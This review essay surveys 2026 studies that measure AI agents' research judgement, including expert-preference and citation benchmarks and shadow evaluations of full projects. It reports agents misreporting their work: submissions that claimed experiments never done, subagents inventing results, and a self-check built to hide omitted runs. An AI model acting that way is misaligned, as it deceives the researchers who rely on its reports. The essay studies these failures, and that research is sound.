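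This calculation depends on the number of failures. Some months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had put the cost of finding ten solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens. Willison (2026) read this as a limit for each problem and remarked that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If each attempt costs c and only one in ten succeeds, the average cost per success is 10c.

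In the October release, large numbers of attempts replaced one kind of intuition, the sense of which problems one can solve. A mathematician needs this sense because she can work seriously on only a few problems in a decade, while a system that can attempt 4,000 needs it much less. But people had already found and stated those problems, often over many years, and neither the number of attempts nor a proof checker determines which results matter.

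The release includes less detail about how the model solved any one problem. Even with a single prompt, the model may have explored and abandoned many approaches before writing its answer. To measure its mathematical intuition, evaluators would need to limit that exploration or record how many approaches it tried.

### Slow trials and noisy scores

Those who think search can replace intuition can point to the mathematics results and to Karpathy's 20 changes. They can add that computing tends to get cheaper while expert time does not, and that systems can learn from their own searches, as the chess network learned from Stockfish's. On this view, better judgement is useful but not needed at the start.

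The opposing view is that many important trials are slow or expensive. Cunningham and Shetty argue that it will be relatively hard for agents to improve the main training of large language models, because results take a long time and testing a change at full scale is expensive. METR notes that a company may have to spend millions of dollars before it knows how a new training method affects a leading model.

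Noisy scores also do more harm to a searcher whose ideas are weaker. Suppose a test passes every good idea but also passes 5% of useless ones by chance. Out of 1,000 ideas from the expert at the start of this section, 200 are good and 40 useless ones pass, so 83% of the passing ideas are good. Out of 1,000 from the beginner, 20 are good and 49 useless ones pass, so only 29% are good. Testing the beginner's 69 passing ideas again would remove nearly all the useless ones, so noise is manageable when a test takes two minutes. It is a serious problem when a test takes a month, because retesting is so slow.

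When trials need a lot of compute, researchers often run them on a small model instead and hope that the results carry over. This worked for Muon, a training method that contributors to the NanoGPT contest invented and developers later used to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. But many improvements to small models don't carry over, and the maintainer of the contest considered the agents' adjustments less useful for other models than typical human contributions. With enough processors, the researcher in the nine-language task could test a thousand filters on her small model, which has 33.5 million parameters. But she could try only a few of them on a large model, and she would still have to judge which ones to try.

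## Can expert preferences or later publications serve as the answer key?

For most large research decisions, such as which problem to work on for the next two years, nobody can try every option and measure the results. Testers therefore have to base the answer key on experts' preferences or on what scientists later publish and cite.

### Two committees, one pile of papers

An expert's preference is a useful answer key only if other experts would usually give the same answer. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has tested this twice. In 2014 it sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they had only 22 in common.

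The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 23.0% of them. If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed about 35.1%. As in the earlier experiment, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. They agreed least about which papers deserved talks or other special attention. One committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

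Such disagreement limits how well anyone can do on a test that uses reviewers' scores. In 2014 the two committees' average scores for the same papers had a correlation of 0.55. If the committees are interchangeable, a model that perfectly predicted the part of the scores they share would reach a correlation of only √0.55, or about 0.74, with either committee's scores.

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also checked the 2014 scores against citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers the correlation. Still, the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at telling good papers from excellent ones.

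Higher agreement would not have solved this problem. "Consistency does not imply correctness," Cortes and Lawrence write. Two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly, even if those papers were not the best.

### The same ideas before and after the work

Conference reviewers see results, but the experts in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) judged ideas that nobody had tried. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing each wrote an idea for a new way of prompting language models, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Seventy-nine reviewers scored the ideas without knowing which ones the AI had written, and rated the AI ideas as more novel (5.64 against 4.84 out of 10).

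The reviewers agreed only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether both halves put the idea in the same group, top or bottom. They did so 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 66.0% on the same measure for NeurIPS 2021. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) but barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

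In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from this collection, 24 by AI and 19 by people. Each researcher received an idea at random within a preferred topic, spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. New reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
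|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower on all four, but with so few projects, those differences could be due to chance.

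Part of the fall may also be luck. The 24 AI ideas had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, while the AI ideas in the full collection averaged about 5.5. Scores that start high by chance tend to drop when the ideas are scored again. That could explain up to half a point of the nearly 1.9-point fall, but most of it needs another explanation. Reviewers of the written ideas had often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers who saw experiments noticed weak results, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements.

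The choice of answer key would therefore have changed the verdict on this model, which beat the researchers when experts judged written ideas but not when they judged finished projects. Both studies cover only prompting methods and a model from 2024, so they are better evidence about the answer keys than about current systems.

### Selecting the cases on which experts agree

One response to poor agreement is to keep only the cases where experts agree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

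To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two people in the other pair.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, but this compares all judgements before discussion with only the confident ones afterwards. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement. It may have helped when researchers felt sure, but the table's last figure for strong confidence is based on only 65 of 353 comparisons.

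They then built the benchmark from pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, because one would otherwise have been in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores matched the answer key about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched it 60% of the time, and the other models tested did no better than chance.

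A simple model shows how much the filter changes the test. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each expert finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53% implies a q of about 0.62, and agreement of 77% implies about 0.87. If one expert's choices are the answer key, even a perfect judge would score only 62% on the unfiltered pairs, but 87% on the selected ones. The filter can therefore reveal differences between models that noise would otherwise hide.

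Filtering for agreement also removes some of the hardest judgements. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. About 37% were problems such as misreading a proposal, confusing text or not knowing earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. Dropping a pair because someone misread it improves the test. But filtering for agreement also tends to discard cases where a researcher correctly expects a technique to fail and her colleagues expect it to work, which is the kind of judgement a taste test should find.

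The formula also assumes that experts make independent mistakes. If all ten researchers overrate fashionable topics, they will agree more often, but the answer key will be less accurate.

### Ten minutes per proposal

Both the researchers and the models judged the proposals on limited evidence. The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals, or about ten minutes for each. A supervisor deciding whether to spend four months on a project would read related papers and perhaps try a small experiment first. The models worked from the proposal text, usually with at most a few thousand tokens of reasoning.

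Even if a test of intuition should be quick, the researchers showed almost no agreement before the discussion, and fast recognition should have produced some. The proposals may have been too similar. One model wrote them all, and Baig and colleagues had already discarded weaker versions in several rounds, so obvious differences in quality were probably gone. Some researchers also judged topics outside their speciality.

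Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest, while the other models did not improve consistently with more effort. The researchers behind the 77% figure had also discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models had to work alone. The comparison leaves open how either would do with a day to work and access to a library.

Part of Fable 5's shortfall has little to do with research. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions but 60% overall, so it must have chosen the researchers' favourite in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Judges were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models often did. Removing the question from those 18 pairs raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points.

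With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and the overlap in proposals between pairs adds to that uncertainty. The gap between 60% and 77% is probably real, but the test is too small to rank models with similar scores.

### Citations as votes

Citations offer far more data than ten researchers can. TastyBench, by Mahajan and colleagues, ranked 38 papers from early 2024 by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. The papers all proposed ways to improve language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared short descriptions of the ideas and predicted the ranking poorly.

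Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, obtained much better results with the same kind of key. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other. A model had to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts, and give the same answer when the order was reversed. Training raised the score of Qwen3-30B, an open model, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training.

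The two tests used different models and also differed in difficulty. Tong and colleagues chose pairs of papers with large citation gaps across whole fields, while TastyBench compared papers on one narrow topic that each had at least 20 citations. Abstracts also usually state what the study found, so a model that reads "our method halves the error" is not judging an untested idea.

The trained model may still have learned something general. It scored 83.1% on papers published after its training data ended. Given pairs of submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, it also picked the one with the better review scores 88.5% of the time. To see whether the model was relying on famous names, Tong and colleagues tested pairs linked to the same faculty member. Training still raised accuracy by at least 8 points.

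A paper can get many citations because its topic is popular. In one published example, the model favours a paper on an optimisation algorithm partly because such algorithms stay relevant for longer than methods of producing training data. That reasoning is sensible for someone who wants citations, but it is little evidence of whether this algorithm is any good. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first.

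They next used a smaller trained judge to reward another model for proposing promising follow-up ideas. Three other AI models rated the new ideas above those of the untrained version in 81.5% of cases, but nobody carried out any of the ideas. Ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also looked better than people's until researchers spent 103 hours carrying out each one. The 81.5% result may therefore show only that the model learned to write ideas that AI judges rate highly.

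### What journals accept

Editors' publication decisions can serve as an answer key, and they come before a paper's citations. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used the standing of the journal that published each paper as their key. They reduced each paper to its research question and theoretical framing, removing the methods, results and names. A model or person then had to say which of four journal tiers had published it, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

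In management research, Gong and colleagues used 120 of these summaries to compare models with 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and with 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Average of 11 leading AI models | 31.1% |
| Majority of the editors, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on earlier journal decisions | 59.2% |

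The best model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model trained on about 4,500 earlier examples. It did considerably better than the editors, but they had a harder task than the table shows. Only about three editors rated each summary, so taking a majority vote removed little noise. The model had also been trained on the same stripped-down format, while editors normally see a whole paper. Agreement within both groups of people was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.03 to 0.05), as one would expect of a low-validity judgement.

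Gong and colleagues argue that a field's collective standards leave a trace in its journals even when individual reviewers disagree, which is close to Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. Their result supports the existence of such a trace, but it is less certain that the trace reflects quality. Trained models reached 85.5% in psychology but only 55.0% in public administration. If psychology journals of different standing tend to publish different kinds of question, a model could do well by recognising the subject. Gong and colleagues call journal tier a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not a true measure of quality.

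### Next year's papers

The answer keys described so far score a choice between existing ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write their own ideas. Each agent could search the literature of one of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had 20 steps to produce a proposal. Zhong and colleagues collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with 11,566 papers people published in those areas between January and August 2026.

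A language model summarised every proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model checked which parts of the proposals matched parts of the papers. Rarer matches, such as those on the research plan, counted for more. The idea score is the weighted share of the human papers' parts that at least one proposal matched.

The 2026 papers do not resemble one another much either. They score only 10.5 to 13.9% against each other, depending on the area. Zhong and colleagues call this score the human level. The agents averaged 18% of the human level, or roughly 2% in absolute terms, and reached 26% of it for the literature they cited. They were much better at matching people's choice of problems than their approaches.

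This comparison favours people in two ways. Someone publishing in August 2026 could have read papers from that spring, but the agents' library stopped in December. A typical group of agents also wrote 300 proposals, while each area had between 1,136 and 5,188 human papers. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this difference in number mattered by having two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers. The scores rose slowly and levelled off far below the human level.

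The agents also ran on six mostly small or inexpensive models: Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon. None is close to the strongest available, such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The 18% figure is therefore weak evidence about what the best systems would propose.

### Scoring originality by conformity

Suppose the researcher in the nine-language task proposes holding back all the Zulu text until the last tenth of training. If twenty groups publish that idea within eight months, IdeaTaste gives her credit, although the field would have had the idea without her. If nobody else thinks of it, she gets no credit, even if it works better than anything they published. An answer key based on later publications therefore undervalues the ideas that the field would be least likely to find without an original researcher or AI system.

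Other keys based on opinion or publication have milder forms of this problem.

| Answer key | What it rewards | What happens to a good idea that nobody else shares |
|---|---|---|
| Expert preferences (TASTE) | Agreeing with a confident researcher about proposals she scored far apart | Counts as the wrong choice if she dislikes it, and drops out if she is unsure |
| Citations (TastyBench; Tong and colleagues) | Picking work that many people soon build on | Ranks low until others take it up, possibly years later |
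| Journal tier (Gong and colleagues) | Recognising the questions that leading journals publish | Ranks low if only a minor journal took it, and is missing if none did |
| Later papers (IdeaTaste) | Proposing what other people are about to publish | Earns nothing |
| Measured outcome (TasteVal) | Getting a better result | Earns full credit once someone has tried it |

Using later publications as the answer key is partly defensible. It rewards ideas that the field had not yet reached when the agent wrote them, and an agent needs to do more than repeat current opinion to produce those. Good ideas also often occur to several people at about the same time. A high score on IdeaTaste would therefore be impressive, but a low score is harder to interpret because the ideas could be either poor or unusual. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the overall spread of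 models' ideas with that of published papers, so no single idea has to match a paper. But it still treats what people happened to publish as the standard.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers scored 96 AI proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. Half of each group had a match on the other side. Reviewers rated expected success from 0 to 100, giving matched proposals 54 and unmatched ones 47. They gave matched human papers 69 and unmatched ones 72. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas.

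This evidence is relevant but does not fully answer the objection. Reviewers' overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals were almost the same (39.2 and 37.9), so the difference lies mainly in expected success, which reviewers in the studies by Si and colleagues predicted poorly from written ideas. Many human ideas that fail never become papers, so the papers had also been filtered for success in a way the proposals had not. The comparison was not really blind either, because reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as written by AI.

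The same study contains a more direct check on the answer key. The table below compares each model's idea score with the reviewers' overall rating of its proposals. The idea scores are averages over the four areas and come from the condition where agents could read one another's earlier proposals.

| Model | Idea score | Reviewers' overall rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
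| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |

Reviewers' ratings put the models in almost exactly the reverse order of their idea scores. The model whose proposals most resembled human research received by far the lowest rating, and the one whose proposals resembled it least received the highest, not far below the papers' average of 49.5. Reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model, so the exact order could easily change. Weaker models may write vaguer proposals, which match more papers. Among these six models, a higher idea score did not indicate better ideas. In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues say that matching alone does not imply quality, which is more cautious than their description of low matching as a deficit in taste.

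Expert preferences and publication records are still useful for predicting which ideas experts will favour and which papers journals will accept. A model that could do this reliably would save a supervisor time and catch many weak proposals. To find out whether a model's judgement goes beyond that, a tester needs cases where the experts were wrong, such as highly rated ideas that failed when carried out, or rejected papers whose methods many laboratories later adopted. The tester would mix these with cases where the experts were right, so that a model could not succeed by always contradicting them. A model that merely imitates experts would get only the second group right. The 43 projects carried out for Si and colleagues could supply a first small set, provided the models being tested had not already been exposed to the results.

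## What happens when agents must run a whole research project?

A reader can judge a written proposal in a few minutes, and an agent working on a TasteVal task gets a score after each submission. A whole research project requires judgements that neither test includes. Suppose the researcher in the nine-language task has to find out whether repeating scarce text harms a language model, instead of improving a score. She has to decide what evidence would answer the question. Results for Zulu alone wouldn't be enough, because the effect might differ between languages. If her first three comparisons show no harm, she has to judge whether repetition is harmless or the comparisons were too small to detect the harm. She may have to abandon her approach after days of work. Without a score to show when she has finished, she also has to judge when the evidence is good enough to convince other people.

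These judgements matter much less when a question has a checkable answer. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of them correctly, for less than $3 per problem on average. But the people who wrote the problems had already decided what to ask and made sure a grader could check the answers.

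### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work. In this design, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is unreliable, and it lets a developer submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

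One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data make its predictions less accurate, but not when the data change without reducing accuracy. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

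Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension. For each paper it had $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for graphics processors, and access to the web. It could start subagents (further copies of the model), one of which reviewed the finished paper as a conference referee would. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

| Original author's rating | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
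|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and 1 means "strong reject". The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines without help, though Kirgis and colleagues had to fix one software bug. The literature reviews impressed both graders, who said that the early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. The agents therefore started with sensible ideas but struggled when those ideas ran into problems. Opus 4.8 also roughly matched the best human results on TasteVal, where it could see from a score which ideas were working.

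### Five recurring failures

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and concluded that the agents had gone wrong by misjudging what a good paper needs. In the personality study, the agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each. David Africa, who graded the paper, objected that this measure might be circular, because the agent had trained the model on text typical of those traits.

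The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. In their own reviews, they never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the graders later made, but they mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

When an approach failed, the agents rarely backtracked far enough. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small or artificial tests. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on arguing that signals from inside the model could not provide a better alarm. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but a few failures can't show that no other signal would work.

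The agents made poor use of their time and money. The personality agent spent just over a third of its model credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although both could check their budgets at any time and were encouraged to use the rest. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer recommended rejection.

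Finally, the agents lost track of instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its best reviewing tool, although Kirgis and colleagues had already paid for it. The software bug may have contributed. It reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the personality agent's five times, each time erasing some of what the agent had been tracking. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the bug changed the results much, because both agents failed in similar ways.

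Breaking a page limit is weak evidence about research judgement, and better software could probably prevent it. Giving up on six approaches in 14 hours seems closer to what people mean by poor taste. Some coauthors blamed a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had become fixed on an early conclusion.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The fire officer gave up his plan and ordered his crew out of the burning house before he knew what was wrong. The agents stuck to their plans even though their reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, which was a clearer warning than the officer had.

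The agents did notice smaller problems. When a test on a second model seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's negative finding, the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. The main agents also caught five cases in which subagents had invented or misreported results. So they could spot individual errors, but they didn't conclude that the whole project was on the wrong track. It would be useful to know whether the TabPFN agent checked results that supported its conclusion as carefully as the one that seemed to contradict it.

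*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), a test of agents on physics research, separates four questions that a grader could confuse: whether a signal exists in the agent's data, whether the agent presents it as evidence, whether the agent identifies it as the important signal, and whether the agent explains what it implies. In the study of repeated text, for example, the Zulu error might start to rise after the fourth pass. That rise could sit in a log file or appear in a chart without comment. The researcher has noticed the anomaly only if she picks it out as important. A grader who finds the rise in her log file and gives her credit for it is crediting her with something the grader noticed.

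Agents also seem weak at deciding what evidence would settle a question. In *TruthInsightBench* (2026), agents received scientific data and a neutral goal, and an AI judge scored the evidence for their claims. Four agents running on the same model earned about 35 of 45 points for evidence that other people could check, but only about 2 of 15 for testing other explanations with controls and almost none of the 10 for confirming a claim on other data. Results from one model may not hold for agents in general, but this pattern matches Africa's and Nguyen's complaints.

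### What the coauthors had predicted

Twelve coauthors predicted the results of the shadow evaluations before the runs. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, with estimates ranging from 10% or less to 95%. Seven expected that a failure would come from a lack of creativity and judgement. Ten expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid.

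The respondents were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty. Nine of the 11 who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, which did not happen. Seven expected selective reporting, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments contradicted them.

The two rejections are weak evidence that the 30% estimate was too high. If each paper had an independent 30% chance of success, both would fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The detailed descriptions of how the agents failed are more informative than the number of rejections.

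Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. Like Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It had the opposite budget problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It did find and use a dataset that had changed in the real world, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial changes.

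### Objections and replies

Kirgis and colleagues accept that two papers can't represent AI research as a whole, but argue that small studies can examine open-ended work in more depth than benchmarks can. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an essay from the same group, adds that an agent may fail a benchmark task for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA, which someone can discover by reading the log. This is a good defence of their explanations for particular failures, but it doesn't show how often agents would fail on other questions.

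The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. Africa wrote, in a side comment he would have left out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". His own approach evidently affected how he saw the work, though it may not have affected the score. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they have released the reviews so that other experts can judge. The AI reviewers lend this reply some support, because they had no rival solution and raised many of the same objections. But they were more lenient, and because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether they would have recognised a good one.

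There was no human comparison either. The original authors had months, and some people cling to failing projects too. A fairer test would give the same question and the same six days to researchers who hadn't seen the paper, then have the original authors grade all the attempts without knowing who wrote them.

Other critics blame the software around the model. Cong Lu, who co-created AI Scientist, an earlier automated research system, said that a more restrictive setup would easily solve some of the problems, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news report. Repeating the experiment in Codex weakens this objection but doesn't rule it out, because Kirgis and colleagues spent less effort refining that setup. When they asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their software after the pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the research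 agents had drawn large conclusions from small tests.

The models have since improved too. Kirgis and colleagues planned further shadow evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Diagnoses of models' failures can become outdated quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how those two models abandoned correct hypotheses or kept wrong ones in unfamiliar game-like environments, where both scored below 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this later model scored 99.9%.

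Progress on whole projects has been slower. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects on which the best agent did at least as well as a person rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Both tests include work other than research, so they are indirect evidence about how newer agents would do in a shadow evaluation.

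A newer study, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), suggests that agents can make better use of criticism. Agents chose their own questions about satellite data, and a critic raised 21 to 26 points in each run, most of which the agents adopted. In every run they changed how they compared or measured things in response, for instance by adding a control, but they never changed which question they pursued. They may again have failed to go back far enough, or their original choices may have been good.

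### Fifteen problems from ten scientists

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more problems. Ten scientists, most of them from United States national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what a successful follow-up would have to show. About half of the problems pose a question, such as how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, and leave the agent to decide what experiment would answer it. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data and had no time limit. Lee and colleagues restarted it up to five times if it stopped before finishing.

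The scientists' conditions became rubrics, and the agents saw the conditions in advance. A submission had to be honest, complete and good enough to meet the scientist's standard. None of the 135 submissions from nine agents passed all three tests, and 114 failed the honesty test, often because the paper did not match its code or claimed work the agent had not done. The table shows some results, including those of Opus 4.8, the model from the original shadow evaluations.

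| Model | Honesty items passed | Other rubric items passed | Papers that passed every honesty item | Papers that met at least 90% of the success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

The newer models are clearly better, although every model has the same headline score of zero. Requiring a submission to pass every item is very strict. An agent with an independent 84% chance of passing each of 20 items would pass all 20 only about 3% of the time, and would probably have no complete success in 15 attempts. Some requirements also concern record-keeping. Required files or records were inadequate in 128 submissions, while 83 submissions missed a scientific target.

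Nobody had pursued these follow-ups before, so some targets may be unachievable, and an honest and careful agent could fail because the scientist's idea doesn't work. GPT-6 Astra judged the submissions and may have favoured its own. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics and the scientists made 112 edits, but the rubrics may still miss standards that the scientists could not put into words.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted weak checks of its own work. Fable 5, for instance, left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then used the same schedule to check for missing results, so the check showed all 41 runs as complete. In 34 submissions, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a poorer solution instead of trying to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol admitted that its method had missed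 its target and done worse on all three new materials, then started writing the paper. The TabPFN agent behaved similarly, but here the behaviour appeared across many more problems.

### Reading the agents' records

People seldom leave a complete record of a research project, but an agent's log can include every command and result. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scores these logs without using the final result or a correct answer. It covers 119 existing runs on 12 tasks in training language models, designing chips and speeding up model training.

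An AI model picks out the agent's written claims and the actions that tested them, and a program checks that every quotation appears in the log. Most scores are the share of opportunities that the agent took. In one run, 33 of 59 checks changed the standing of a written claim, and the agent drew a lasting conclusion from 30 of 62 experiments. The run's score for experiments is the average of these two shares, 0.52. Other scores cover how well results support the agent's claims, how it handles ideas that the evidence contradicts, and whether it manipulates the evaluation. Klahr and Dunbar had found that some people begin with a hypothesis and others with an experiment, so Shi and colleagues describe such habits without ranking them.

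The logs show that agents often mistook noise for improvement. In the training-speed task, only 16% of the results that agents called improvements were real, and 60% of follow-up experiments built on a false one. In chip design, 29% of claimed improvements were real, no higher than the share among results on which the agent had given no verdict. The strongest human experts in TasteVal avoided this mistake by measuring how much results varied before trusting a small gain.

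Successful runs also kept exploring. The number of ideas first tested in the second half of a run correlated at 0.53 with how well the run ranked, while the total number of steps had almost no correlation (0.03). In chip design, fourth and later attempts at the same idea made up 36% of experiments but produced only 10% of the gains. The typical chip-design run stopped after 19% of its allowed time, and the best run on each task stopped later than the worst. These results support Kirgis and colleagues' view that their agents settled too early and stopped too soon.

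Late exploration may not cause success, because better agents may have more ideas left to try. When the same model attempted a task twice, the better run had tested more ideas late in the run in 11 of 16 pairs, which would happen by chance about one time in ten.

These scores have a weakness as a measure of intuition, because they depend on what the agent writes down. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.08 for experiments on the language-model tasks, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.51. Shi and colleagues explain that a model scores low when its record leaves out its reasoning. An agent that recognised a good experiment at once and ran it without comment would look careless, as might an expert who could not explain her choice. Shi and colleagues therefore used only the agents' actions to compare successful and unsuccessful runs.

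### What each kind of grading can reveal

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) graded whole projects by their outcomes. They took five published papers, withheld each paper's method and asked an agent to find a better method than those it started with. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 attempts. This result doesn't show which of the agent's decisions were at fault in the failed attempts.

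| Evidence | What it can show about judgement | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measured outcome | Whether the agent's choices together produced a better result | Which choices mattered, and any goal that has no agreed measure |
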